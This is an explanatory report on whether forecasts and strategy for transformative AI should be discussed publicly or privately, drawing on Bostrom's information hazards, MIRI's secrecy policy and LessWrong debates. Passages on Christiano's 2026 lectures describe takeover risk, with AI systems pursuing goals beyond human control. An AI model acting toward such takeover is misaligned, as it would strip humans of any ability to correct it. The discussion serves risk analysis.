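# Whether strategy for transformative AI should be discussed in public or in private

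## What is being discussed, where, and what could go wrong

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing. People who expect such systems disagree about when they will arrive, how developers might build them and how to prepare. They also disagree about whether to discuss these questions in public. Some would keep the sensitive parts among people they trust, while others want the whole discussion to be public so that strangers can check the arguments and voters can hear them. Others take a middle position, that what to say should depend on the audience.

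For example, a researcher might know of two published techniques that nobody has yet combined. She thinks combining them would remove the main obstacle to transformative AI, so she expects transformative AI in about five years, while most of her colleagues expect it in twenty-five. She can publish her predicted date, her reasons for it, both, or neither.

If she publishes both, colleagues can test the argument and may find a mistake in it. But an engineer who had never thought of the combination can also try it, and publication would then help make the forecast come true. If she publishes only the date, the engineer has much less to work with, but her colleagues cannot examine the argument and must either trust her or ignore her. If she publishes nothing, she doesn't reveal the shortcut to anyone who has not already found it, but if she is right, governments and other researchers will keep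 preparing for the wrong decade. She could also publish the combination as an ordinary technical paper and leave out the forecast. This is the option that academia rewards, but it looks like the worst one for safety because it gives the engineer the shortcut without warning anyone.

### Dates, reasons and the line between them

People in the field call estimates of when transformative AI will arrive "timelines". Stating a timeline as a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the timelines of Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which leaves 60% for later dates or never. Both "probably after 2040" and "about one chance in seven by 2030" are fair summaries of that forecast, but a government would prepare very differently depending on which one it heard.

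Timelines are one kind of strategic information. In *Clopen AI*, an opinion piece for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) divided information about AI development into technical and strategic. Technical information includes research papers, data and source code. The settings with which a company trained its latest model are also technical. Strategic information includes goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of a company's ethics board. It also covers plans and judgements about who is ahead, such as a company's belief that it leads its rivals by six months.

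Krakovna distinguished strategy from technical information because the case for openness may differ between them. She reported the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that openness about strategy probably does good in both the short and the long run. Openness about technique, in his view, does good at first but may later do harm by intensifying the race, meaning competition in which developers give up safety for speed because they fear that a rival will be first. Krakovna thought papers and data less dangerous than code, since other people often cannot rebuild a system from its paper without a long search for the right settings. A developer might also publish the code that defines a system's goal and withhold the code that pursues it, so that outsiders could judge the goal without getting what they need to build the system.

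Krakovna's rule of sharing strategy and guarding technique is hard to apply to the researcher with the two techniques, because her date is strategic but her reason for it is technical. If she follows the rule, she publishes the date without the argument for it, and other people have little cause to believe it. This must happen often, because a forecast about a technology is usually a conclusion from facts about that technology. The rule is workable for ethics boards and company goals, but it gives much less guidance on timelines.

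### Who may listen, and who may ask

People discuss strategy for transformative AI in settings that differ most obviously in how many people they reach. One-to-one conversations reach the fewest. Closed drafts, which an author sends to a few chosen readers for comment, reach more, followed by off-the-record meetings. Many of these meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal who the speaker was, where the speaker works or who else took part.

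That protects people while still letting ideas spread. The institute sums up the spirit of the Rule as sharing what one has learned without saying who said it. Such a meeting helps a good deal if you are an official who would get into trouble for predicting transformative AI by 2030. It does almost nothing for the researcher with the two techniques, because she worries that the idea will spread, with or without her name on it. She would need a promise of confidentiality, which is stricter than the Rule.

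In a strategy exercise, participants play companies and governments through several imagined years of AI development, responding to each other's moves. Specialist forums reach more people. The best known in this field is LessWrong, a website where anyone can read the arguments and registered users can reply. Its members have long debated secrecy in public, and *Information Hazards*, a page on the mirror site GreaterWrong, lists posts on the subject from 2007 to 2025. They include a 2020 call for a policy on dangerous AI information, a policy that the AI company Conjecture wrote for its staff and posted in 2022, and a 2024 question about whether people were censoring themselves. Newspapers, television and popular podcasts reach the most people.

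| Setting | Who may listen | Can listeners ask questions? |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one talk | One chosen person | Yes, at once |
| Closed draft | Readers whom the author picks | Yes, in written comments |
| Off-the-record meeting | Invited guests | Yes |
| Strategy exercise | Invited players | Yes, and they can test a claim by acting on it |
| Specialist forum | Anyone who finds the page | Yes, though the author may not answer |
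| Mass media | Anyone | Rarely, unless an interviewer asks for them |

In this report, a discussion is public if anyone interested can read or hear it, even if few people do. An obscure forum post and a front-page story are both public, though fewer people notice the post.

The two right-hand columns can vary independently, though people tend to conflate them because small gatherings usually allow questions and large audiences usually do not. A confidential memo that employees may read but not answer is private and allows no questions, while on a forum any passing expert can challenge the author in front of everyone. Much of the praise for private discussion is really praise for questioning, which lets a listener ask what a claim rests on and lets the speaker notice and correct a misunderstanding. That is a good reason to prefer a private setting where chosen people can question one another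 to a television clip, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to a public debate with a well-informed opponent. The worry about the engineer concerns only who is listening, so questioning does not reduce it.

### Information hazards

The standard vocabulary for that worry comes from Bostrom (2011). *Information Hazards* defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some forum authors write "exfohazard" when the harm falls on people other than the one who learns the information, but Bostrom's term covers harm to the learner and to others.

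That definition covers only true information. If the two techniques do not work together, the researcher's argument gives nobody a shortcut. Publishing it might still frighten people for no reason or send money to the wrong place, but Bostrom deliberately excluded harms caused by false information. "This forecast is dangerous to share" and "this forecast is wrong and will mislead people" are therefore separate objections to publishing, and a critic who raises both at once should explain which one applies.

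Bostrom also did not try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. Someone who calls a forecast an information hazard therefore still has to show that its danger outweighs its value to the people who would hear it. Four of the thirty or so types Bostrom listed cover most of the debate about AI strategy.

An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can enable harm even without the details. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, an idea that might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The researcher's suggestion to combine two techniques is a hazard of this kind, even if she writes no code. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 published techniques, and an expert who names a promising one spares everyone else most of the search. Bostrom added that a demonstration alone can have the same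 effect. When a company demonstrates a new AI capability without explaining it, its rivals still learn that it is possible.

A *data hazard* is a risk that comes from specific data, and Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The closest equivalent in AI is the numerical weights that make up a trained model, or the complete code for training it. Conversations about timelines and plans seldom contain such data, so comparisons with blueprints do little to justify secrecy about strategy.

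Ideas that are already public can still pose an *attention hazard*, the risk of pointing people towards something they could have found for themselves. Suppose an obscure paper had proposed the researcher's combination years ago. Citing it would disclose nothing new, but she would be singling out one proposal among thousands and lending it her reputation. Bostrom warned that clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide it may conclude that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A well-known specialist who announces a near date "for reasons I cannot share" runs the same risk, because anyone who knows her field can start guessing what those reasons are.

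A *signalling hazard* is the risk that a statement will reveal something harmful about the person who makes it. Bostrom had in mind subjects that attract cranks, which serious academics avoid to protect their reputations, leaving important questions unstudied. Forecasts of imminent AI long carried this stigma, and a young researcher could reasonably fear that making one would make her look like a crank or a salesman. A statement can also leak information. If an employee of a leading AI company suddenly halves her public estimate, rivals may infer that she has seen something at work, whatever reasons she gives. Of the four types, this one bears most directly on the bare date, because leaving out the technical argument does not remove the hazard.

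### What had become public by 2026

In 2019 some groups working on AI risk kept even their dates private, a practice over which forum members quarrelled that year. Since then dates have become easy to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that Sam Altman of OpenAI was going around talking about building superintelligence within a few years. Kokotajlo added that many employees of the leading companies expected something like the scenario. OpenAI has also attached a month to one of its aims. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI model that can advance AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

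Christiano went further on 9 November 2026, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the transcript that Rob Wiblin (2026) introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as helpless as one individual facing the US military. He thought the chance would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hoped for much better odds and stressed that no such number comes from a quantitative model.

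A "high" risk can be below 50%. In September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The timelines he gave Patel in 2023 were for a different event, but the two are connected because AI cannot take over before it is capable of doing so. If capable AI led to a takeover half the time, a 15% risk by late 2029 would require a 30% chance of having such AI by then, which is double the chance he gave in 2023 for 2030.

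Christiano's position makes his openness more striking. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI, and until 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, though in Toronto he spoke only for himself. Wiblin, who has followed his work for over a decade, remarked that Christiano had published little in recent years. But BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes him addressing a convention hall and an online audience. He had met reporters the month before, and soon after the event he defended the same views under questioning on Patel's podcast.

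The information still withheld is mostly evidence, plans and the abilities of unreleased AI systems. Christiano complained in Toronto that companies hold the key information, Infobae reports. A few days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company, which makes the AI model Claude, was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted much of the information behind it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also describes the details as commercially sensitive and concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Fear of speeding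 up the race and fear of losing business would lead to much the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell from the published version which mattered more.

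## The case for keeping strategic reasoning private

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor argued on LessWrong that several pressures were pushing people to believe that AGI would arrive soon. She added that those who wanted to discuss AI strategy only in private offered scary stories but little evidence. The most careful defence of privacy came from a user called Vaniver, who replied to her post. Vaniver worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and helped run LessWrong, but was speaking for neither.

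### When a reason is also a recipe

Vaniver started from the problem facing the researcher with the two techniques, calling them technology X and technology Y. Vaniver thought that even a few more scientists trying the combination could bring the date forward, and that early talk about whether nuclear weapons were possible carried a similar danger. On this argument, publishing does the most harm when the forecast is right.

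The forecaster might be wrong, for example because people have already tried to combine X and Y and failed, and she has not heard. Vaniver accepted this as a real drawback of secrecy, but thought that private discussion avoids much of it, because a few well-chosen colleagues may know the crucial fact. Suppose each colleague has a one-in-three chance of knowing about the failed attempt, independently of the others. If she asks five of them, the chance that at least one can correct her is about 87%. Asking another five raises it only to 98%. So a small circle can catch most errors of this kind if its members know different things, but the chance is much lower if they are friends who read the same papers.

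Another commenter pointed out that the likelier an argument is to be wrong, the less harm publishing it is likely to do. Vaniver mostly agreed. If the researcher gives her argument a 10% chance of being right, and a right argument would bring AI forward by three years, publishing it would bring AI forward by less than four months on average. The case for privacy is therefore strong only when a researcher has good grounds for confidence, though people with only a hunch often think they have such grounds.

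Publishing a strategy while withholding the technical reasons for it may not keep those reasons private because, as Vaniver argued, strategy implies details. For instance, a plan that puts biosecurity first implies a technical judgement about how dangerous biology is compared with other sciences. Similarly, a safety group that moves all its staff onto one type of AI system reveals which type it expects to matter, even if it never explains why.

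### What Soviet planners read into the Space Shuttle

Vaniver illustrated this with the Space Shuttle. The US government said the Shuttle would save money, but anyone who did the calculations could see that it wouldn't. Soviet planners assumed the Americans were rational and concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret use. They built a copy to be ready when that use became clear. As far as Vaniver knew, there was no secret use. But Vaniver thought that if there had been one, the Soviets could probably have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't, even if they would never have thought of it unprompted.

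The history of the two programmes supports the outline of this story. NASA had promised dozens of cheap flights a year but never managed more than nine. Soviet analysts distrusted the American cost figures and suspected a military purpose. Their government approved its own shuttle in 1976, and the resulting orbiter, Buran, flew in space once, without a crew, in November 1988. But a military use was easy to suspect even without the cost figures, because the US Air Force had openly influenced the Shuttle's design. It had asked for a large cargo bay and for wings that would let the Shuttle glide far to either side of its path, and it planned to launch military missions from California.

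The example shows that rivals treat an unexplained decision as evidence and may spend a fortune acting on it. It doesn't show that they can work out the secret, since the Soviets copied the vehicle without ever learning its supposed purpose. The example is also awkward for anyone who wants to publish conclusions but withhold reasons, because that is roughly how the American programme looked from Moscow. Someone who takes Vaniver's lesson seriously would have to hide the conclusion too, along with any hiring or spending that revealed it.

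### How silence tilts the public record

Vaniver thought that when people must keep the reasons for a forecast private, even explaining why could mislead readers. Suppose someone has five reasons for keeping a discussion private and can safely state three. Readers will assume those three are the whole case, and a critic who answers all three will seem to have won. Saying only that the balance of reasons is against publishing tells readers less but doesn't mislead them.

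When asked for an example, Vaniver described a student who hopes to advise governments and fears that they will hold applicants' youthful opinions against them. The student cannot write "I want to hide my views on this subject" under a real name, because that admits there is something to hide. The example shows convincingly that privacy can protect the student's career, but it gives the rest of the world no reason to want the views hidden.

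Vaniver's most important point was that people who worry about a danger may avoid discussing it in public, which leaves sceptics unopposed. Suppose Alice worries about biological weapons but says nothing publicly, for fear of giving terrorists ideas. A sceptic then writes that such weapons are very hard to use and countermeasures waste money. Alice could refute this by explaining how to make one work, but she would rather let people believe something false than publish instructions. Because nobody replies to the article, readers conclude that nobody had a rebuttal.

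If enough worried experts stay silent, the public record stops reflecting what experts think. Suppose 100 specialists split evenly on whether a danger is real, and 20 of the sceptics publish but only two of the worried do. A reader will then find ten sceptical articles for every worried one. Vaniver saw a sign of this in Taylor's post, which said she would have published something substantially different, or nothing at all, had she found merit in the technical arguments that AGI was coming soon. Vaniver argued that free discussion is biased when some people are less free to speak than others, and that readers should allow for this. Vaniver didn't conclude that worried people should win by default, and said that nobody should be able to hijack a group's thinking by citing unspoken dangers.

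It is hard to say how much to allow for the public record's tilt toward later dates. Companies that sell AI have commercial reasons to announce that powerful AI is near, which pushes the record toward earlier dates. By 2026 many prominent people were publicly predicting early dates, so any remaining tilt probably affects the technical arguments behind those dates more than the dates themselves.

Another forum user, dxu, who had no connection with MIRI, considered the position of somebody like Alice. One commenter had argued that the public generally benefits from better beliefs about AI strategy, so people who keep their strategy secret invite suspicion. dxu replied that this is only a starting presumption, and that Alice may have specific evidence that outweighs it. She cannot show outsiders that evidence if they need to know the dangerous idea to understand why it is dangerous. If they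 demand her reasons, an honest Alice must either reveal something she correctly believes to be harmful or let people assume that she is lying to gain status. dxu thought the second outcome especially worrying in a field with so few researchers.

This is a good objection to treating silence as proof of bad faith. But it doesn't mean outsiders should believe Alice, because someone who is only hiding a weak argument can say the same thing. Her critic answered that she could still argue from historical cases or confide in someone both sides trust, and that she would deserve to lose some reputation if she refused every such offer. dxu also worried that if Alice knows people will press her to justify her secrets, she may avoid lines of thought that would lead to them.

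### MIRI's closed research

MIRI, which works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, had already based a research policy partly on that worry. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its research would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI's decision as the most extreme reaction so far to worries about the misuse of AI.

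One of the reasons Soares gave was that it is hard to predict what a theoretical insight will lead to. He illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster, and if MIRI's ideas were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. An insight like that might help people build powerful AI five or ten years later, and researchers often can't tell in advance which kind they have. Soares concluded that MIRI should release results late, perhaps very late.

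He also thought that publishing changed how researchers think. Some at MIRI, himself included, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet worked out. When MIRI held closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, participants reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The policy let them explore an idea first and consider later whether to release it. The evidence for this is the participants' own reports, which can show that they felt freer but not that they produced better research.

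The remaining reasons had little to do with danger. Soares compared MIRI's early ideas to the laboratory journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were far less useful to other people than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. Writing up half-formed thoughts for outsiders would take time and help few of them. Soares acknowledged that under the policy MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, would get less outside criticism, and would leave other researchers unable to build on its work as it progressed. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the policy would still speed up MIRI's research considerably.

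Soares's argument about danger depends on timelines. He wrote that secrecy about a new theory matters less if existing methods are already close to producing AGI, because the theory then has little time to make AI more powerful. In the argument about X and Y, short timelines are instead a reason for secrecy, because the missing piece is what makes AI imminent. Someone who expects AI within three years because companies are spending more on familiar methods has little to keep secret under either argument.

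Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that its slow progress was part of the reason for giving up on it. He could not tell whether the fault lay with MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. He did not list secrecy as a possible cause, and nobody can rerun the project in the open to find out whether it was one. MIRI published some work that year, including a new framework for thinking about agents, but warned that its public output was unrepresentative and that it also kept most of its other research private by default.

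Outsiders could therefore learn little from the failure. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, complains that for some areas of research, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or how it turned out. A researcher who had worked with Soares later wrote that the group had feared its ideas would reach OpenAI through other safety researchers and speed up OpenAI's work. In the researcher's view, the group did not have enough evidence to believe this and should have shared more.

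The policy covered research results, so it bears only indirectly on forecasts and plans. On a public website, Soares explained MIRI's aims, its reasons for secrecy and the drawbacks it expected, which counts as openness about strategy in Krakovna's sense. He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted the same from others. In *A challenge for AGI organizations*, Rob Bensinger reports that they praised OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan, though they disagreed with it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs.

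Two of Soares's reasons apply to strategy. A forecaster who explains which obstacle she expects to fall next is offering a research idea whose consequences she can't predict. She may also think less honestly about dates if she knows she must publish her conclusions. The comparison with Faraday fits strategy poorly. Physicists could wait for Maxwell, but a government that must decide this year whether to prepare for AI has to use the rough forecasts available.

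MIRI has since become a public campaigner. According to its 2024 strategy update, it began to put policy and communication ahead of research in 2023, because it had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time and because the public had reacted more sensibly to warnings about extinction than it had expected. The update describes candour as generally a good default and does not mention the 2018 policy. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* sets the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, which MIRI could hardly do without explaining its reasons. It still keeps some work private. MIRI's recap of its 2024 communications work mentions at least one large project that it was not yet ready to discuss, because some of its work "requires discretion or timing".

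In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee confirmed that MIRI had made its research private years earlier for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. But the employee thought readers were giving that fear slightly too much weight, and said it was not why MIRI doesn't publish a complete list of its outputs and spending. Outsiders had apparently blamed the secrecy policy for gaps in what MIRI published that had other causes, which is likely to happen to any organisation known for keeping dangerous secrets.

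### Closing the circle further

Tamsin Leake proposed a much stricter rule on LessWrong in 2024. MIRI had restricted its own staff, whereas Leake wanted everyone to keep nearly all ideas and research about AI among trusted alignment researchers. Leake argued that far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, and that they have more money, so they will get more use out of almost any insight. Leake's concern is whether alignment succeeds before somebody builds superintelligence. An idea that helps both groups can therefore do harm overall if it helps the first group more.

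Leake would not make exceptions for ideas that are already public. If a dangerous idea is 85% of the way to being common knowledge, Leake argued, people should avoid pushing it to 87%. This is about the strictest possible response to what Bostrom called an attention hazard. Leake admitted that researchers had no good system for sharing work privately, and advised those who could not keep their ideas to themselves to stop thinking about AI. Leake still supported some public discussion of strategy, and wanted people to keep posting things that improve others' judgement or help those building powerful AI see the danger in what they are doing.

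The best objection in the thread used Leake's own numbers. One commenter assumed that ten times as many people work on making AI powerful as on making it safe, that the two groups are equally able, and that safety research would go half as fast if its researchers stopped publishing. Even if every safety researcher switched sides, progress towards powerful AI would speed up by only about 10%. On those figures, not publishing would fail Leake's own test, because it could delay superintelligence from ten years to eleven at most, but would delay alignment from ten years to twenty.

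The 50% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that safety researchers are not especially likely to make AI more powerful by accident. Another commenter offered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a counterexample. The commenter said it came out of safety research and let OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a product with wide appeal. The first commenter doubted that the example undermined the assumption. Others added that researchers have more ideas than they can test and ignore most of what they read, so a suggestion on a forum seldom changes what a company does. If they are right, the researcher with the two techniques has less to fear from publishing than Vaniver supposed, at least until she runs the experiment that shows her idea works.

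Ruthenis (2022), in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, feared instead that powerful people would understand AI too well. In Ruthenis's scenario, researchers have solved alignment and can make a superintelligent AI pursue any goal they choose, but a dictator or a religious fanatic could use the same method. Ruthenis thought that most people have never worked out what they would want for the whole future, and that an AI enforcing their current wishes forever could create a world worse than extinction. People who understand how powerful such an AI would be, and that it could serve any goal, may start to wonder whether it could serve their own.

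Ruthenis therefore wanted to keep that understanding from governments, armies, the general public and most rich people. Campaigners could still say that more powerful AI will lead to disaster, as long as they were vague about why, and they could argue in detail with the heads of AI companies and leading researchers. Ideally, a small group of altruistic, philosophically minded people, probably from the forum's own community, would make the final decision about the AI's goals. Ruthenis admitted to feeling like a supervillain when writing this, and wasn't sure the post should exist.

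One commenter questioned whether governments and armies would overlook the problem until AGI arrived, since they employ capable people and would surely take an interest as AI became more frightening. If they were going to take over the leading projects anyway, the commenter argued, it would be better to explain the problem to them early so that they could think about it beforehand. Ruthenis answered that AI might arrive too suddenly for governments to catch up, and that human extinction would be better than a victory for the wrong government.

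Events soon supported the commenter. According to MIRI, by the end of 2023 the majority leader of the US Senate had opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday was. Ruthenis was happy for politicians to worry about disaster, and the question doesn't show that senators had started to see AI as a way to impose their own values on the future. But officials who hear a vague warning have a reason to ask for details, and the details were already on the internet.

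Later, in the comments on *We're all in this together*, Ruthenis argued that governments, including China's, could understand the danger and agree to ban AGI. Another user objected that officials would see an AI able to topple governments within hours as "a weapon you had better get immediately". Ruthenis agreed that framing the danger was a hard problem, and suggested a message that would make people think of a nuclear accident.

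## The case for discussing strategy openly

Vaniver was answering a post by Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, whose title called short AI timelines a scam. Taylor began with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and said that many of its reasons were secret, because anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner. When she described this to a colleague, he called it a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought he had immediately identified the most likely explanation.

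Outsiders who can't examine an argument have to judge the person making it, and Taylor thought there were too many rewards for exaggerating. Funders pay more for a technology that is ten years away than for one that is fifty. She cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project then won around a billion euros in European backing. She thought concern for status also encouraged exaggeration, because AI researchers had tended to mock or shun critics who doubted their methods.

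### Two earlier scares

Taylor gave two precedents in which fear of a rival brought in money. In the late 1950s the US Air Force warned of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department started its own large AI programme. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals, and some American computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had played up the threat to get government money.

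The missile gap is better evidence against secrecy than Japan's project is. President Eisenhower had reconnaissance photographs that made him doubt the gap, but he kept them secret, so voters heard the alarm without the best evidence against it. Japan announced its project openly and Americans still exaggerated the danger, although openness did let everyone see the project miss its goals.

In the comments, Taylor made the more general argument that dxu was answering. The public's beliefs about AI strategy could improve, get worse or stay the same, and she thought that anyone who wants them to be worse owes the public a reason. dxu argued that this presumption settles little, because the argument sounds just as sensible when almost any other subject replaces "AI strategy". It would sound sensible about methods for making pathogens, where most people accept that some facts should stay secret.

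Taylor's argument also treats the public as one person, but anything the researcher with the two techniques publishes will reach both voters and rival engineers. Still, the presumption rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who would keep a whole subject private. They should have evidence about that subject, not just a general feeling that AI is dangerous.

### What silence costs the people who keep it

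Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the practical case in the same thread. He thought forecasters could publish their probabilities while withholding the technical arguments behind them. But he thought the lack of good public discussion of timelines caused four serious problems.

One argument for open discussion is that private discussion leaves safety researchers more likely to be wrong, and so to spend years on the wrong problems. Vaniver's small circle of colleagues is unlikely to catch a mistake when few people know the relevant fact. If one expert in a thousand knows why an argument fails, five colleagues have about a 0.5% chance of including such a person, while 2,000 expert readers have about an 86% chance. Not every reader who spots a mistake will point it out, but the gap is large enough that publishing would still help if many stayed silent. Brian Tomasik's *Why I Prefer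 Public Conversations* (2012) similarly argues that comments from strangers may be the most useful, because an author is least likely to have met their ideas before.

Taylor's own post is a small example. She had quoted a machine learning researcher's tweets to show how the field treats its critics. He politely commented that she had quoted him slightly out of context and explained what was missing. She added a note linking to his comment. If she had sent the post only to friends, she might never have heard from him.

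The second drawback Ngo identifies is duplicated work. When nobody writes the arguments down, each newcomer has to reconstruct them, work out why other people disagree and decide whom to trust. If 50 researchers each spend two weeks on this, the field loses about two years of one person's work. A public page saves much of that effort because people can find it by searching and link to it without asking permission. But Tomasik recommended public discussion only for subjects that aren't sensitive, so his list of benefits doesn't settle whether a particular forecast should be discussed publicly.

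Silence also prevents common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Suppose ten senior researchers would each sign a call to slow down, but only if at least five others did. If each of them thinks the rest disagree, nobody signs, even though all ten want a slowdown. Private conversations can correct this mistake for two or three people at a time, but a public statement can correct it for all ten at once, because each can see that the others have seen it.

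The last drawback of secrecy on Ngo's list is lost credibility. Other AI researchers who hear that safety researchers have secret reasons for alarm may conclude that the reasons are poor. Safety researchers need these people's cooperation most, since many of them build the systems causing the alarm.

Ngo also doubted that the secrets were worth much. He had told Vaniver that mistaken arguments do little harm, and he thought predictions of this kind are usually mistaken. He also thought safety researchers had no compelling advantage over thoughtful machine learning researchers in predicting how AI would reach human level. He compared the dispute to a hypothetical one around 2000 over whether to publish the idea that an AI could improve itself and quickly become far more capable. Publishing could have inspired somebody to build such an AI, but Ngo thought publishing was clearly right.

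That comparison is harder to defend than it was in 2019. A forum user later listed the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps in part of DeepMind, among the main effects of efforts to reduce the danger from AI, but was unsure whether the overall result was good or bad. Ngo may still be right, because the early arguments gave safety research most of its ideas and members, but publishing them clearly had some of the effect that advocates of secrecy feared.

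### What happened to Taylor's scepticism

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger, objected to Taylor's using words like "lie" and "scam" for people who honestly report conclusions they reached through unconscious bias. Taylor answered with the example of Bernie Madoff, the financier behind a huge investment fraud. She wrote that she didn't know how far Madoff was aware of lying, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way. That is a fair point about how frauds can keep going, but it doesn't show that the forecasters' conclusion was false. Madoff's scheme failed because the money wasn't there, and Taylor would have needed an equally solid reason to think AGI was far off.

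Alexander's more serious objection was that she had looked for bias on only one side. He suggested that one could call the Democratic Party a scam by listing the social pressures that lead people to support it while omitting similar pressures on Republicans. He added that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so the optimism of business executives had little to do with them. Another commenter replied that nonprofits and universities also profit from alarm, because a technology with great opportunities and great risks is excellent advertising for people who sell advice.

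There was also pressure the other way. One commenter said that long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers. Many of them remembered earlier collapses in funding, the commenter said, and feared another if the hype failed. The commenter named several prominent researchers who had called AGI distant, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could warn freely about the danger. Taylor accepted that people are drawn towards mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines, and said one could allow for that separately. Alexander had asked for an estimate of which bias was larger, but she didn't try to give one.

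When Sarah Constantin joined the discussion in 2019, she expected the public to turn from seeing AI as a cure for everything to wanting it banned, and she feared for the funding of useful research. Six years later, she wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. She said that the people promoting AI, whatever their motives, had been "straightforwardly directionally correct" that others underrated it. She still thought that some of them argued badly and were too quick to reduce human thought to what machines could already do.

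Progress since then has been strong evidence against Taylor's scepticism about dates. The 20-year forecast she treated as a probable lie runs to 2039 and now looks cautious, and a reader who had used her post to decide when AI would arrive would have prepared for the wrong decade. Her list of incentives was accurate, but a claim can be true even when people have a financial reason to make it.

Her complaint about secrecy holds up better. As with Alice, outsiders in 2019 couldn't tell good secret reasons from bad ones, and that was a problem whether or not the forecast was right. Constantin changed her mind because of AI's visible success, which anyone could see without access to secrets. And if the organisation did have good reasons, withholding them did more harm than Taylor supposed, because governments and other researchers could have used several more years of warning.

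### Hiding what one wants governments to do

Some advocates of openness care more about honesty than about forecasts. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour ran Conjecture, the AI company that had published a policy for keeping its dangerous research secret, so they had no general objection to keeping techniques secret. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they objected to people hiding their views on policy. Leahy and Alfour had met many people who privately wanted progress towards AGI to stop but thought a stop was politically impossible. To avoid seeming extreme, these people campaigned for something milder and didn't mention that they wanted a stop.

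Leahy and Alfour called this lying if it predictably gives listeners a false belief, even when every sentence is true. They also thought it was bad strategy. Experts help set the "Overton window", the range of policies that one can propose and still be taken seriously, though AI researchers often treated it as fixed. Each expert who wants a stop but keeps quiet makes the next person who asks for one look more isolated, and listeners had repeatedly told Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority even among people worried about AI.

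Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its AI becomes more capable and to pause if the safeguards fall short. They complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used such policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Their policy proposal followed the same logic as Ngo's argument about common knowledge. They wanted a major funder and a research group to announce together that, in a sane world, progress towards AGI should stop. Safety staff at AI companies could then echo the announcement, and eventually the companies' leaders could too.

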